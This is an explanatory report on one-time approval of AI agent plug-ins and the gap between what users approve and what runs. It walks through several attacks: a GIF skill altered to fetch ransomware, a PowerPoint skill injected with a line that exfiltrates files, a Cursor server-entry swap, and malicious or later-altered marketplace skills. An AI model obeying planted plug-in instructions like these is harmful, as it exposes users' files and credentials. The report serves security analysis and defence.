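# One-time approval of AI agent plug-ins and the gap between what users approve and what runs

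## What a user approves when installing an AI agent plug-in

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and call online services as well as write text. Plug-ins extend what an agent can do, for example by giving it a company's procedure for filing expenses or connecting it to a database. Strangers write many of these plug-ins, and users find them in public catalogues, much as they find phone apps. In many agent products, the user approves a plug-in once, at installation, and that approval covers much of what the plug-in does afterwards. This design is the single-consent model. The consent gap is the difference between what the user understood and approved and what the approval lets the plug-in do.

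### Agents, runtimes and the kinds of plug-in

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request, for instance to open a file or run a command. A second program, called the runtime, carries out the request and passes the result back to the model. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are runtimes. The model's context is the text it has as input at any moment (the user's messages, the runtime's standing instructions and the results of earlier actions).

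The runtime also determines when to pause for the user's approval, and it can block an action. Anthropic states that in Claude Code the runtime enforces the permission rules, and that instructions to the model can change what the model attempts but not what the runtime allows.

The simplest kind of plug-in is a skill, a folder with a plain-language instruction file called SKILL.md. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. The file must begin with a name and a description, and the instructions follow. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for PDF files, which includes a script that extracts the fields of a form. Several dozen agent products have adopted the format, according to *Towards Secure Agent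 Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared message format for connecting AI applications to outside systems. It may run on the user's machine or a remote one. A server gives the agent new operations to call, such as searching a company's records, whereas a skill mostly provides instructions for doing something.

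According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, a Claude Code "plugin" is a directory that can hold skills, MCP servers, additional agents and hooks. Hooks are commands that the runtime runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Anthropic uses the word "plugin" only for these bundles, but skills and MCP servers are also plug-ins in the general sense.

### From installation to a running script

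In Claude Code, a user can install a single skill just by placing its folder in the right directory. But for a bundle, Anthropic describes a details pane that opens before installation and shows the bundle's description and usually a list of the skills, hooks, servers and other components it will add. The user then chooses whether to install it for every project on the machine, for all collaborators on one code repository, or only for themselves in that repository.

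The pane lists components by kind. Anthropic's description of it does not mention the files the components will read or the addresses they will contact. For a bundle from a local or custom marketplace, the pane may show only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation, so the user agrees before seeing what they are. Claude Code also installs any other plug-ins the bundle depends on, and Anthropic notes that a bundle's MCP servers start automatically once the user enables the bundle.

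Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes the stages that follow a skill's installation. At startup, the runtime puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation. Each skill takes up about 100 tokens there (a token is a word or part of a word). When the user asks for something, the model compares the request with the descriptions and picks a skill that seems relevant. The plug-in's author therefore writes the text that the user relies on when deciding whether to install the plug-in and that the model relies on when deciding whether to use the skill.

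Once the model picks a skill, it reads all of SKILL.md, usually fewer than 5,000 tokens, into its context. In Claude Code, the instructions stay there for the rest of the session. They may refer to other files in the folder, which the model reads as needed, or direct it to run one of the scripts.

The runtime executes scripts, unlike instructions, and only their output enters the model's context. As Anthropic points out, this saves tokens, because a long checking script adds only a short result such as "Validation passed". Code also behaves the same way every time, while steps the model improvises may not. But the result "Validation passed" doesn't show whether the script also copied a file to another computer. The model could open the script and read it first, but the loading process doesn't require this, and the design's efficiency depends on the model usually not doing so.

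Claude Code extends the standard further. According to Anthropic, an author can embed a command in the skill's text, and the runtime runs the command and replaces it with its output before the model reads the skill. The feature is intended to supply current information, such as the latest changes to a project, but anything else the command does also happens before the model sees the skill.

### Installing, allowing one action, and saving a rule

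People use "approve" for three separate decisions. Installing a plug-in makes its instructions and tools available to the agent. Approving a tool call permits one action that the agent is about to take. Saving a rule stops the runtime from prompting the user about actions of a certain kind.

According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode starts with permission only to read, and the runtime asks the user before the agent edits files or runs commands that could change the system. A short built-in list of reading commands needs no approval. In Anthropic's example, the agent tries to run a project's tests, and the prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, `npm test`. The user has four options. "Yes" approves this one command, and "No" rejects it. The third option switches to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user.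 The fourth is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *".

That last answer approves the current command and every future command that begins with those two words, because the asterisk in the rule stands for any text. Claude Code writes the rule to a settings file in the repository and applies it to future sessions anywhere in that repository. A yes to file edits for the session looks similar on screen but lapses when the session ends.

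Suppose a user installs a skill that converts images, then asks the model to convert a photograph. The model selects the skill, reads its instructions and requests permission to run the bundled script. If the user has saved no relevant rule, the runtime prompts the user for approval, even though the skill is already installed. Later runs may not prompt the user, either because the user chose "don't ask again" or because the skill's author listed the command in allowed-tools, an optional field that Claude Code treats as advance approval for the turn that invokes the skill.

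### The consent gap as a difference between two sets

Li and colleagues define the consent gap as *A* − *D*, the set of actions that an agent can take but a particular skill does not declare. *A* is the set of all actions available to the agent, including file operations, network calls and launching other programs. *D* is the subset of *A* that the skill declares in its description and optional fields. A skill can in principle direct the agent to do anything in *A*, because the model interprets the instructions directly and the specification does not require any runtime to restrict a skill to the actions it declares.

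For the image converter, running on the user's own laptop, a coarse version of the two sets might look like this:

*D* = {read the chosen image, write the converted copy}

*A* = {read the chosen image, write the converted copy, read the user's other files, change or delete those files, send data over the network, download a program, start a program}

*A* − *D* = {read the user's other files, change or delete those files, send data over the network, download a program, start a program}

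The user had two actions in mind, but the approval also allowed five others. In a 2025 demonstration, a GIF-making skill used these additional permissions to run ransomware.

The difference *A* − *D* measures how far the user's information falls short of what they grant, not how dangerous the skill is. A skill described as "manages all your files, programs and downloads" would leave *A* − *D* almost empty on the same laptop while having the same power. *D* is also imprecise, because authors write descriptions in prose. An honest converter might need to download an image library the first time it runs, and "converts images" neither includes that step nor rules it out. The format provides no way to check a skill's instructions against its description.

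Li and colleagues also say that installation actually grants *A*, in all future sessions and without confirmation of individual actions. The specification does permit this, but the claim does not hold for every product. In Claude Code, the ordinary permission settings still apply to any tool that the skill has not pre-approved, so if a model in Manual mode tried to delete a folder on a skill's instructions, the user would normally see a permission prompt.

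Prompts for individual tool calls narrow the gap a good deal when the model carries out the conversion step by step, because the runtime can prompt the user before each command that changes something. They narrow it rather little when the skill packs the same steps into a script, because the user sees only one request to start one program. Without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, that program can then do any of the five undeclared things with the user's own privileges.

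Li and colleagues base their argument on specifications, product documentation, published studies and reported incidents. They did not test what users understand when they approve a plug-in, so *D* is only a proxy for that understanding. Users know more than the description contains if they read every file before installing, and less if they only skim the name.

### What makes the gap wider

Approval persists after the task that prompted it. A converter that someone installed for one set of holiday photographs is still available months later with the same access, and new sessions do not ask the user to renew the approval. Its effects can even outlast the plug-in. Many agents read standing instructions at startup from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and a skill that can write files can change those too. The agent would then behave differently in sessions that never use the skill, and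 deleting the skill would not undo the change.

A single approval also covers both reading a picture and deleting a folder, whether or not anyone can reverse the result. In a bundle, it extends to the calls that the parts make to one another. Red Hat (2026) describes a chain in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script and the script reaches an MCP server. The users "consented to an install", in Red Hat's words, but did not approve each of these steps individually.

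Finally, the approval applies to the skill's identity, not to the version the user saw. If the author, or an intruder who has taken over the author's account, rewrites the instructions, the approval covers the new text too. Claude Code watches its skill folders and applies an edited SKILL.md within the current session. That suits people who are writing their own skills, but it also means that altered instructions can take effect without a restart or a new installation.

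### Why the gap differs between products

The skills specification leaves enforcement of these properties to each runtime, so none of them is enforced the same way everywhere. The programmer Simon Willison called the specification "heavily under-specified" when it was released as an open standard. Its description of the allowed-tools field includes the caveat that support "may vary between agent implementations" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Claude Code uses the field to skip prompts, while Mistral AI states that its Vibe agent reads the field but does not enforce it.

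Larger differences come from where the skill runs. According to Anthropic, a skill in Claude Code has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Through the Claude API, the service that developers build on, it runs in a sandboxed container with no network access and cannot install packages. On claude.ai, it may have full, partial or no network access, depending on user and administrator settings.

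For the image converter running in the API's container, *A* no longer includes sending data or downloading a program, so the number of undeclared actions falls from five to three. Those three affect only the container's contents, not the laptop's files. The same folder with the same description therefore has a much smaller gap in one product than in another by the same company.

Google's Gemini CLI asks for approval more than once. Google's *Managing Agent Skills* describes one confirmation when the user installs a skill from a remote address and another each time the agent activates a skill in a session. According to Google's *Agent Skills*, the second prompt shows the skill's name, its purpose and the directory it will be able to access. Approval at installation is therefore not enough for a skill to start work later. However, the user still has to accept or decline the skill as a whole,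 and people who see many prompts may stop reading them.

A runtime can reduce *A* without knowing what a skill needs, but then nobody can tell whether it has reduced *A* enough. Li and colleagues consider this the deeper weakness of the format. A user may learn that a converter runs with network access, but the author has made no binding statement that the user could use to judge whether it should.

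### What changed when add-ons moved to the user's machine

OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on launched in 2023, did come with such a statement. Each had a manifest, a machine-readable list of the operations it offered and the kinds of value each operation accepted. ChatGPT could call only the listed operations. The plugins ran on their providers' servers and put no code on the user's computer. In the notation above, *A* and *D* were nearly the same, at least for the user's own machine.

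| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2023–2024 | From November 2024 | From October 2025 |
| Where the code runs | The provider's server | A remote server or the user's machine | A managed container or the user's machine, depending on the runtime |
| What the author must declare | Every operation | The tools on offer, but not the server's own use of files and network | A name and a description in prose |
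| What the user enables | A plugin for one conversation | A server, at installation | A skill, across sessions |
| Review before publication | Mandatory in OpenAI's store | None required | None required in the major community marketplaces |

The older design also had risks. Iqbal systematically evaluated OpenAI's plugin ecosystem and found plugins that demonstrated the potential for the security and privacy problems the study was designed to find. A manifest limits which operations the model can request, but it doesn't control what the provider does with the data it receives.

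MCP kept part of the declared interface. A server describes its tools in a structured form, and the agent can call only those tools. But a server that runs locally has the user's privileges, and the declaration does not cover the files it opens or the connections it makes.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", where a host is the application that contains the agent. This "must" is not binding, because the specification gives such words binding force only when they are in capitals. The specification also says that the protocol cannot enforce the principle, and it recommends that implementors build suitable consent steps themselves. Li and colleagues likewise find no mandatory confirmation of each action in MCP.

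Skills then replaced the structured interface with prose and put scripts in the same folder. The change made sense because writing a ChatGPT plugin took programming skill, plugins could not express a procedure with many steps, and few developers or users adopted them. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut the system down on 9 April. A skill needs only a text file and can use everything the agent can do, which is why people find skills useful and also why *A* − *D* is so large.

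## The GIF-making skill that ran ransomware

Anthropic publishes an open-source skill that makes animated GIFs. In autumn 2025 Inga Cherny, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, altered a copy so that it also ran ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. She disclosed the problem to Anthropic on 30 October, with a working example, and published her account on 2 December as *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (2025), using the phrase "consent gap", which Li and colleagues later adopted.

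### One added function

The original skill appears to be *Slack GIF Creator*, whose catalogue page on skills.sh lists image sizes, colour limits and animation styles such as shake, bounce and spin. Cherny added one function to the skill's code. It looked like a finishing step for the GIF, but it downloaded and ran an external program. In the test, that program was MedusaLocker, real ransomware, which encrypted the files on the test machine.

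The change took little expertise. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware*, Cherny asked Claude Code where in the skill to put it. "Anyone can do it, you don't even have to write the code," she said.

Cherny ran the test in a controlled environment. Li and colleagues write that users approved the skill, but Cherny reports no users outside her own team and no victims. She does not state what protective software the test machine had or how many times the team repeated the run. MedusaLocker is a known family of ransomware, so antivirus software on an ordinary office computer might have caught it. The test shows that approving a skill could lead to encrypted files, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

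### What the user saw and what ran

Put in order, Cherny's account looks like this:

| Stage | What the user saw | What the user approved | What ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the GIF | A request to use the skill, with a general warning about its code | Use of the skill | No script yet |
| Making the GIF | The main script, which looked harmless | Running that script | The GIF code, then the added function |
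| After the GIF | A normal result and no new prompt | Nothing further | The downloaded ransomware |

The added function was in the skill's folder, where anyone who opened the right file could read it. Reading the folder would not have revealed the ransomware, which was on a server elsewhere until the function fetched it.

Cherny says the result would be the same in what she calls "strict mode", in which Claude shows the user any new code it has written and waits for approval. (Anthropic's nearest current setting is probably Manual mode.) The user can read that code but not the skill's own files. This fits the design of the GIF skill, which the skills.sh page describes as a toolkit. Claude probably writes a short program that calls the toolkit's ready-made functions, and the user approves that program without seeing what the functions do.

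Claude's own review did not stop the ransomware either. Axios reports that Claude checked the skill's visible code before running it but could not see what the skill would download later. Neither account makes clear whether that code included the added function. If it did, Claude read an instruction to download and run an unknown program and allowed it, which would be a worse failure than not opening the file.

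### Whether more prompts would have helped

Cherny describes the ransomware as running "after one approval", and elsewhere writes that users see only part of a skill's behaviour "even with multiple approvals". The two statements are compatible because every approval comes before the script starts. Once running, the script sends its requests directly to the operating system rather than through the model, so Claude Code doesn't prompt the user for further approval.

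If Claude Code saved no approvals and asked every time, the user would see the same script before each GIF, whether the server was offering a harmless file that day or ransomware. Repeating the prompt would give the user no new information. The user needed to know what the script would do once it was running, and a prompt that displays the command or the top layer of code doesn't show that.

In other attacks, the number of prompts does matter. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025), published six days before Cherny's disclosure, describes a similar experiment with Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint presentations. The researchers added a line telling Claude to run a backup script after each edit, and the script sent the presentation to an outside server. Claude Code asked for permission to use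 the skill, then asked twice for permission to run Python commands. Each time, the researchers chose the option that stops further questions. These saved approvals usually covered the backup script, so the file left the machine without another prompt. In its closing summary, Claude told the user that it had made a backup.

If the researchers had approved only one command at a time, Claude Code would presumably have asked about the backup script too, and the user could have refused. But the prompt would have named a backup script, and Schmotz and colleagues point out that such a name looks less suspicious than an open request to send data to a web address. Even with the extra prompt, the user would have had no reason to refuse in either experiment.

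The result from Schmotz and colleagues is useful partly because they work at research institutes in Tübingen, whereas Cato sells security products and advertises them alongside Cherny's article. Cato's commercial interest does not make its test wrong, but it shows in the estimates that accompany the test. Cherny argues that a single approval could lead to a multimillion-dollar incident, citing Anthropic's 300,000 business customers and IBM's estimate that a ransomware incident costs $5.08 million on average. Neither figure measures how likely such an incident is.

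Cato's later summary, *Highlights from the 2026 Cato CTRL™ Threat Report* (Maor, Cherny and Simonovich, 2026), overstates the case further. It presents the test as a sign that AI is "enabling threat actors in operational stages of an attack", although no threat actor took part. Criminals did run campaigns with malicious skills in 2026, but the GIF test is not evidence of them.

### Anthropic's reply

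In response to Cherny's report, Anthropic said that skills run code by design and that users are explicitly asked before a skill runs, with the warning "Claude may use instructions, code, or files from this Skill." It added that "it is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills," and did not treat the behavior as a flaw to fix. Anthropic gave Axios the same answer when asked for comment.

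Cherny agreed that skills are meant to run code, but she was concerned about how much the first approval allows. Once a user has approved a skill, she wrote, it can read and write files, download and run more code, and open network connections, all without further prompts or any sign on the screen. She also called these permissions persistent. The test supports her claim about prompts, since the ransomware ran without a new one. It is weaker evidence of persistence, because she describes a single chain of events and no second session.

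Anthropic's warning is accurate, but it applies equally to the original GIF skill and Cherny's altered copy, since both contain instructions, code and files. Even a careful reader learns only that code may run, which doesn't help in choosing between the two copies. The user then has to decide based on the source alone.

Trusting the source would have been enough for someone who took the GIF skill directly from Anthropic. Someone who found the altered copy in a catalogue or a social media post could have believed they were also relying on a trusted source, because the copy makes GIFs just as Anthropic's does. Li and colleagues note that no marketplace requires a verified identity to publish, so users often have only a name and a download count to judge by.

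For skills from less trusted sources, Anthropic tells users to read the bundled files, paying attention to code dependencies and to anything that connects to outside addresses. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) similarly recommends treating a skill as a software dependency (other people's code that one's own work relies on), reading all of it before use, and comparing each part with the stated purpose.

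A programmer who followed that advice could well have caught the altered GIF skill. The function that fetched the ransomware was visible even though the ransomware itself wasn't, and a programmer would have good reason to refuse a GIF maker that downloads and runs an unnamed program. But Schmotz and colleagues expect many users of skills to be non-technical, and many skill files to be long and to refer to further files. A user who can't read Python would have to ask someone else to check the skill.

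### The objection that every program works this way

The risk Cherny demonstrated is arguably not specific to skills, since most programs that a person installs on a laptop can also read that person's files, fetch more code and encrypt a folder. Anthropic tells users to treat installing a skill like installing software. Cherny similarly advises treating skills as executables, and in an interview with Axios she compared them to PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool that attackers adopted to deliver malicious programs.

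The objection is correct about how much a skill can do, and Cherny hardly disputes that. The differences are in how a person comes to run the program.

Users usually choose a skill by its plain-language description. Li and colleagues observe that the stated purpose affects only whether someone installs the skill, because a skill with any other stated purpose would have the same reach. People choose ordinary software by its description too, so this is a difference of degree, but an installer is recognisably a program, while a skill is a folder whose main file reads like a set of notes. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) calls the exposure from installing a skill "consequential but largely invisible at the point of decision".

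Anyone can also download a skill, change a few lines and upload it again, and Cherny gives examples of social media posts that offer skills and promise instant productivity. Programmers have dealt with tampered code libraries for years, but the risk may be new to the people now installing skills. Cherny did not test how many people would install her altered copy, but a later experiment suggests the number could be large. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that in June 2026 the security firm AIR promoted a test skill with an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

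The clearest difference from ordinary software is that the agent selects the skill. When a user asks Claude for a GIF, Claude chooses which skill to use, whereas a person editing a photograph chooses the image editor themselves. Claude Code may still ask the user to approve the skill, but only after Claude has chosen it.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes an agent that receives a harmless request, searches a public marketplace and installs a matching skill by itself. Nobody has to read even the skill's description first. Cherny's test did not involve this kind of installation, but Anthropic's reply is weakest here, because users can hardly be responsible for judging a source they never saw.

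### Isolation and scanning

Cherny's first recommendation is to run Claude in a sandbox or virtual machine with limited access to files and the network. She does not report testing the altered skill in one. Isolation would probably have changed the outcome greatly, because ransomware can encrypt only the files it can reach, and a function without network access cannot download anything.

Schmotz and colleagues also tested their PowerPoint skill in the more restricted web version of Claude, which allowed outgoing connections only to package managers, the services that supply code libraries. This limit stopped the backup script from sending data. The researchers then rewrote the skill so that Claude's reply included a link whose address contained a password from the last slide. A user who opened the link would have leaked the password despite the network limit.

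Anthropic has since taken over part of the checking for some customers. Its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a service for Enterprise customers in which Claude examines each third-party skill or plugin when someone uploads or edits it. Those that pass install normally, those that get a warning remain usable but carry a caution banner, and those that fail are blocked unless someone with the right permission overrides the result. Anthropic turned the service on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. This differs considerably from the reply Cherny received a year earlier, although Anthropic still tells users to install skills only from sources they trust.

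The service has gaps that bear on the GIF case. It covers uploads to Claude, Claude Cowork and Enterprise plugin marketplaces, so a developer who copies a folder straight onto a laptop for Claude Code apparently bypasses it. It does not examine skills the organisation already had when the service was turned on, and Anthropic says a pass does not guarantee safety. A scanner can also check only what it receives. AIR's test skill passed scanners from other companies that analysed only the files in the package, and AIR had put the harmful instructions on a web page. Cherny's ransomware was also outside the package, but a scanner could still have flagged the function that fetched it.

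## Plug-ins that changed after they were approved

Cherny's altered GIF skill was already harmful when it was installed, but other plug-ins become harmful only later. Reading such a plug-in carefully before installing it gives no protection if the old approval still covers the new content.

The new content can arrive in the plug-in's own files, in a software package that the plug-in downloads, or on a web page that the plug-in directs the agent to read. A fix for one of these may not address the other two.

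### An approval stored under a name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has the server's name, the command that starts it on the user's machine, and optional arguments for that command. Programmers on the same project usually share this file along with the code. In 2025, Cursor read the file whenever someone opened the project and asked them to approve any entry they had not yet approved.

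Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied the approval only to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit the shared file could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then swap the command while keeping the name. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt, and did so again each time the colleague reopened the project. In the researchers' demonstration, the swapped command gave them access to the other person's machine.

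An attacker needed write access to the shared repository or, according to Cursor's advisory, to the file on the target's machine. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes the advisory and gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Tenable, another security company, says nobody exploited the flaw before it was disclosed.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so the evidence for the fix comes from Check Point's own test of the new version. In that test, Charikov and colleagues found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a prompt, and the changed entry has no effect until the user approves it.

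This resolves the case they reported, but an entry in a configuration file only points to a program. If the approved entry starts a script in the project folder, a colleague can rewrite the script without changing the entry, and a comparison of old and new entries would find no difference. Charikov and colleagues do not describe a test of that situation.

### Changes outside the plug-in's own files

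SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes a hypothetical case in which the plug-in's files never change. SafeDep, which makes a tool for vetting software packages, imagines a skill that tidies up code by running a short Python script. The script names one package it needs but doesn't specify a version, so when the agent runs it, a standard Python tool fetches the latest version from PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages. The package is harmless when someone reviews the skill. A month later its author publishes a harmful version, and the tool fetches that version the next time the agent runs the script.

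A user could reread the whole skill folder before every run and see no changes, because the code that runs "is determined at runtime, not at review time", according to SafeDep.

This is a constructed example, and SafeDep does not report an attack that used it. The company concedes that the same weakness exists in any open-source software that leaves its dependencies unpinned, meaning that it does not name the exact versions to use. Pinning would fix the weakness, but it is optional, and an author planning an attack has good reason not to do it. The runtime or the marketplace would have to require it.

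The test skill that AIR advertised on Instagram in June 2026 relied on a web page instead. The skill offered to build a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool, and linked to a site for setup instructions. According to The Next Web, AIR first asked the maintainers of a popular GitHub collection to include the skill. The collection had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are users' public bookmarks. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and anyone who looked it up then saw the collection's star count. The link initially led to the real Stitch documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script that sent AIR the user's email address.

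In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's main file and the traces of its acceptance on GitHub, and found no malicious line in the file. It has the agent treat the linked documentation as the final authority, install the Stitch software if it is missing, and avoid bothering the user with technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a young tool whose setup changes often. Only the web address was wrong. It belonged to AIR, not Google, and a user who didn't already know Google's address could not have noticed.

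Hoppe could check the file and its acceptance because both are public. The Next Web advises scepticism about AIR's count of 26,000 agents because AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. But even a tenth of that number would be a lot for a test that AIR says took less than an hour to prepare.

For its next study, AIR took over repositories behind 925 skills already in use instead of writing its own, which affected 134,000 agents, according to its September 2026 report *Plugin4Shell*. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by an investor in the company, says AIR did this by registering dead links from which the skills still drew packages and prompts. The skills' authors need not have intended any harm, but they had lost control of an address, and their users' approvals now covered whatever its new owner put there.

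PromptArmor, a security company, analysed 1,046,413 skills from the main marketplaces and found that 52.1% include an external package or web address. For about half of these skills, then, someone who reviews only the skill's folder has not seen everything the agent may use. The figure includes well-maintained libraries and ordinary links, so it doesn't show how many skills are dangerous.

### What one approval meant at scale

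Criminals ran at least two large campaigns with skills in 2026, and only one of them depended on a change after publication.

The earlier campaign targeted OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, through ClawHub, the marketplace where its users find skills. ClawHub let almost anyone upload skills by default (The Hacker News, 2026). On 1 February, the security company Koi discovered a coordinated batch of malicious skills there and named the operation ClawHavoc. Koi counted 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign (Underhill, 2026).

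The larger number that people often cite comes from *ClawHavoc*, a later analysis by the Chinese security team Antiy CERT. *ClawHavoc* counted at least 1,184 malicious skills that had appeared on ClawHub up to then, so the number may include skills from outside the campaign. After a large clean-up, 3,498 skills remained on the platform, about three for every malicious skill that had appeared.

Many of the skills posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency. Another 29 had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own program. According to Koi, the attackers used AMOS, a program that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

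These skills were already malicious when they were uploaded, so the attackers did not need to change them later. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News says the skills tricked users into running harmful commands. At least some victims therefore took a further step after installing them, so the failure was not limited to the one-time approval.

The July campaign started with harmless files. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to a GitHub account that copied all of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on 2 July 2026 and published the copy under a nearly identical name. Exact copies of Paperclip's useful skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July and began to collect installations. On 11 July the attacker added the same installation guide in seven places. An agent that followed the guide downloaded and ran a program that searched the machine for passwords and access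 keys and sent them to the attacker. On macOS and other Unix systems, the program checked 127 locations.

That same day the skills reached eighth place on the site's daily trending list. Their main files still described ordinary tasks. The harmful line was in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Skills load in stages to use fewer tokens, and this also hid the line from view.

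By 2 August, the installation counters for the whole family totalled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs warns that this figure counts installations, not people. It also combines several skills that refer to one another, and some of the installations date from when the files were clean. The number of victims is unknown.

The same attacker also tried PyPI, with much less success. Security researchers spotted the first package, published on 13 July, in under two hours, and the second, published on 20 July, within an hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after the attacker altered them. Zenity (2026) describes another malicious skill that went undetected for several months and passed 250,000 installations. Zenity sells security for AI agents and launched a skill-testing service in the same announcement, but Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, both acted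 on its July findings.

### Tying the approval to exact content

A version-bound approval applies only to the exact content the user approved, so it lapses when that content changes. It usually relies on a content hash, a short string that a program computes from one or more files. The same content always gives the same string, and changing even one character gives a different one. With a modern hash function, there is no practical way to construct a different file that gives the same string.

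When a user approves a plug-in, the runtime stores a hash of the plug-in's files with the approval. Before each later use, it hashes the current files and compares the result with the stored hash. If the two match, the runtime proceeds without a prompt; otherwise, it treats the plug-in as new and prompts the user for approval.

Palo Alto Networks' *Trust and Remove Trusted Skills* documents a product that lets organisations approve a specific version of a skill. When an administrator trusts a skill, the product records the approval for that bundle's exact fingerprint. Later scans of the same version pass even if they find problems. If the skill changes, its fingerprint changes too and no longer matches the recorded approval.

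The agent also acts on material it fetches while it works. If *E*ₜ stands for that material, the check confirms that *F*ₜ equals *F*₀ and establishes nothing about *E*ₜ. Applied to the cases above, with a hash that covers only the plug-in's own files, the check gives these results:

| Case | What changed after approval | New prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's server entry | The command in the entry | Yes |
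| Code-formatting skill | A package on PyPI | No |
| Landing-page skill | A web page | No |
| ClawHavoc skills | Nothing needed to change | No |
| Paperclip copies installed before 11 July and updated later | The installation guide | Yes |
| Paperclip copies first installed after the guide was in place | Nothing needed to change | No |

The altered GIF skill would also have passed, because its files were the same before and after approval.

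The July campaign takes up two rows because the change affected two groups differently. Someone who already had a clean copy would have seen a prompt when updating it. Someone who found the skill on 20 July would have approved the malicious version, and the hash would then have protected that version against changes. The popularity figure that misled the second group had begun to build up while the files were clean. A marketplace could address this by tying its counters to content too, so that a skill with a new installation guide would not keep its old total.

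Hashes can also cover packages. Programmers already use lock files, which list the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, and a runtime that refused anything not on the list would have stopped the code-formatting skill from picking up the new release. Hashes are harder to use for web pages, because documentation often changes for legitimate reasons. A hash of the Stitch page would have stopped matching whenever Google corrected a sentence. A server can also send one page to a reviewer and another to an agent, so the runtime would have to check the copy the agent received.

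Tying approval to one version also works only if the agent checks that it received that version. Some marketplaces pin each plug-in to one commit, a saved state of the repository with its own identifier. AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the repository could return different code, and the agent would install it without any action by the user. AIR says that marketplaces cannot fully close the gap and that users must update their agents. It also says that customers of its own marketplace were unaffected. That claim serves AIR's commercial interest, though the missing check it describes is a specific flaw.

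### A question at every update

Cursor's fix is about as strict as a version-bound approval can be, so it can prompt users often. A person with twenty plug-ins, each updated twice a month, would face forty extra prompts a month. Nearly all would be about harmless changes, some as small as a single space.

Those prompts help only if the user can tell a good change from a bad one. A failed hash comparison shows that something changed, but not what. For a server entry in Cursor, the runtime can display the old and new commands side by side. A programmer then has good reason to refuse if a harmless command has become one that opens a connection to an unknown machine. The Paperclip update would have been much harder to judge. It added an installation guide, as legitimate updates often do, and the user would have had to find the one dangerous line in it. So a "yes" in the table means that the user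 gets another chance to refuse, which may not help much when the skill is a long prose document.

Refusing updates is also risky. People who stayed on an older version of Cursor to be safe would have kept the flaw that version 1.3 fixed.

Asking for approval again only after significant changes would require a definition of "significant". This is manageable for structured data. Cursor could compare the command and its arguments and ignore the spacing between them, which would remove the most unnecessary prompts at almost no risk. It is harder for a skill, which is mostly prose, because small edits to prose can matter a great deal. The only thing wrong with AIR's skill was an address, and an update that changed one address in a legitimate skill would look like a routine correction.

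Another definition counts a change as significant when a plug-in's new version requires more permissions than the old one, which is roughly how browsers treat updates to extensions. Applying this definition requires a complete list of permissions, which skills don't have. Even with such a list, it would have missed the attacks in the table, because the attackers didn't need more access than the plug-ins already had. Cursor's entry could start any program both before and after the swap, and the Paperclip skills could already direct an agent to run commands.

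An organisation can instead have one reviewer check each new version for everyone. The Next Web similarly recommends a single controlled source for skills, with a new check whenever anything changes. One review of each update, by a person who has time to read it, then replaces forty prompts for each employee. If the reviewer is an automated scanner, though, an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes. The security firm Trail of Bits did this in June 2026 with ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners built into skills.sh. Scanners also disagree widely. In research that The Next Web cites, seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags.

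If a runtime waited a day before accepting new package versions, both of the July attacker's PyPI packages would have been exposed as malicious before anyone's agent installed them. The same delay would not have helped on skills.sh, where nobody raised the alarm for three weeks. A delay helps only if someone else finds the problem before it ends, and it also holds up urgent security fixes.

### No recall for installed copies

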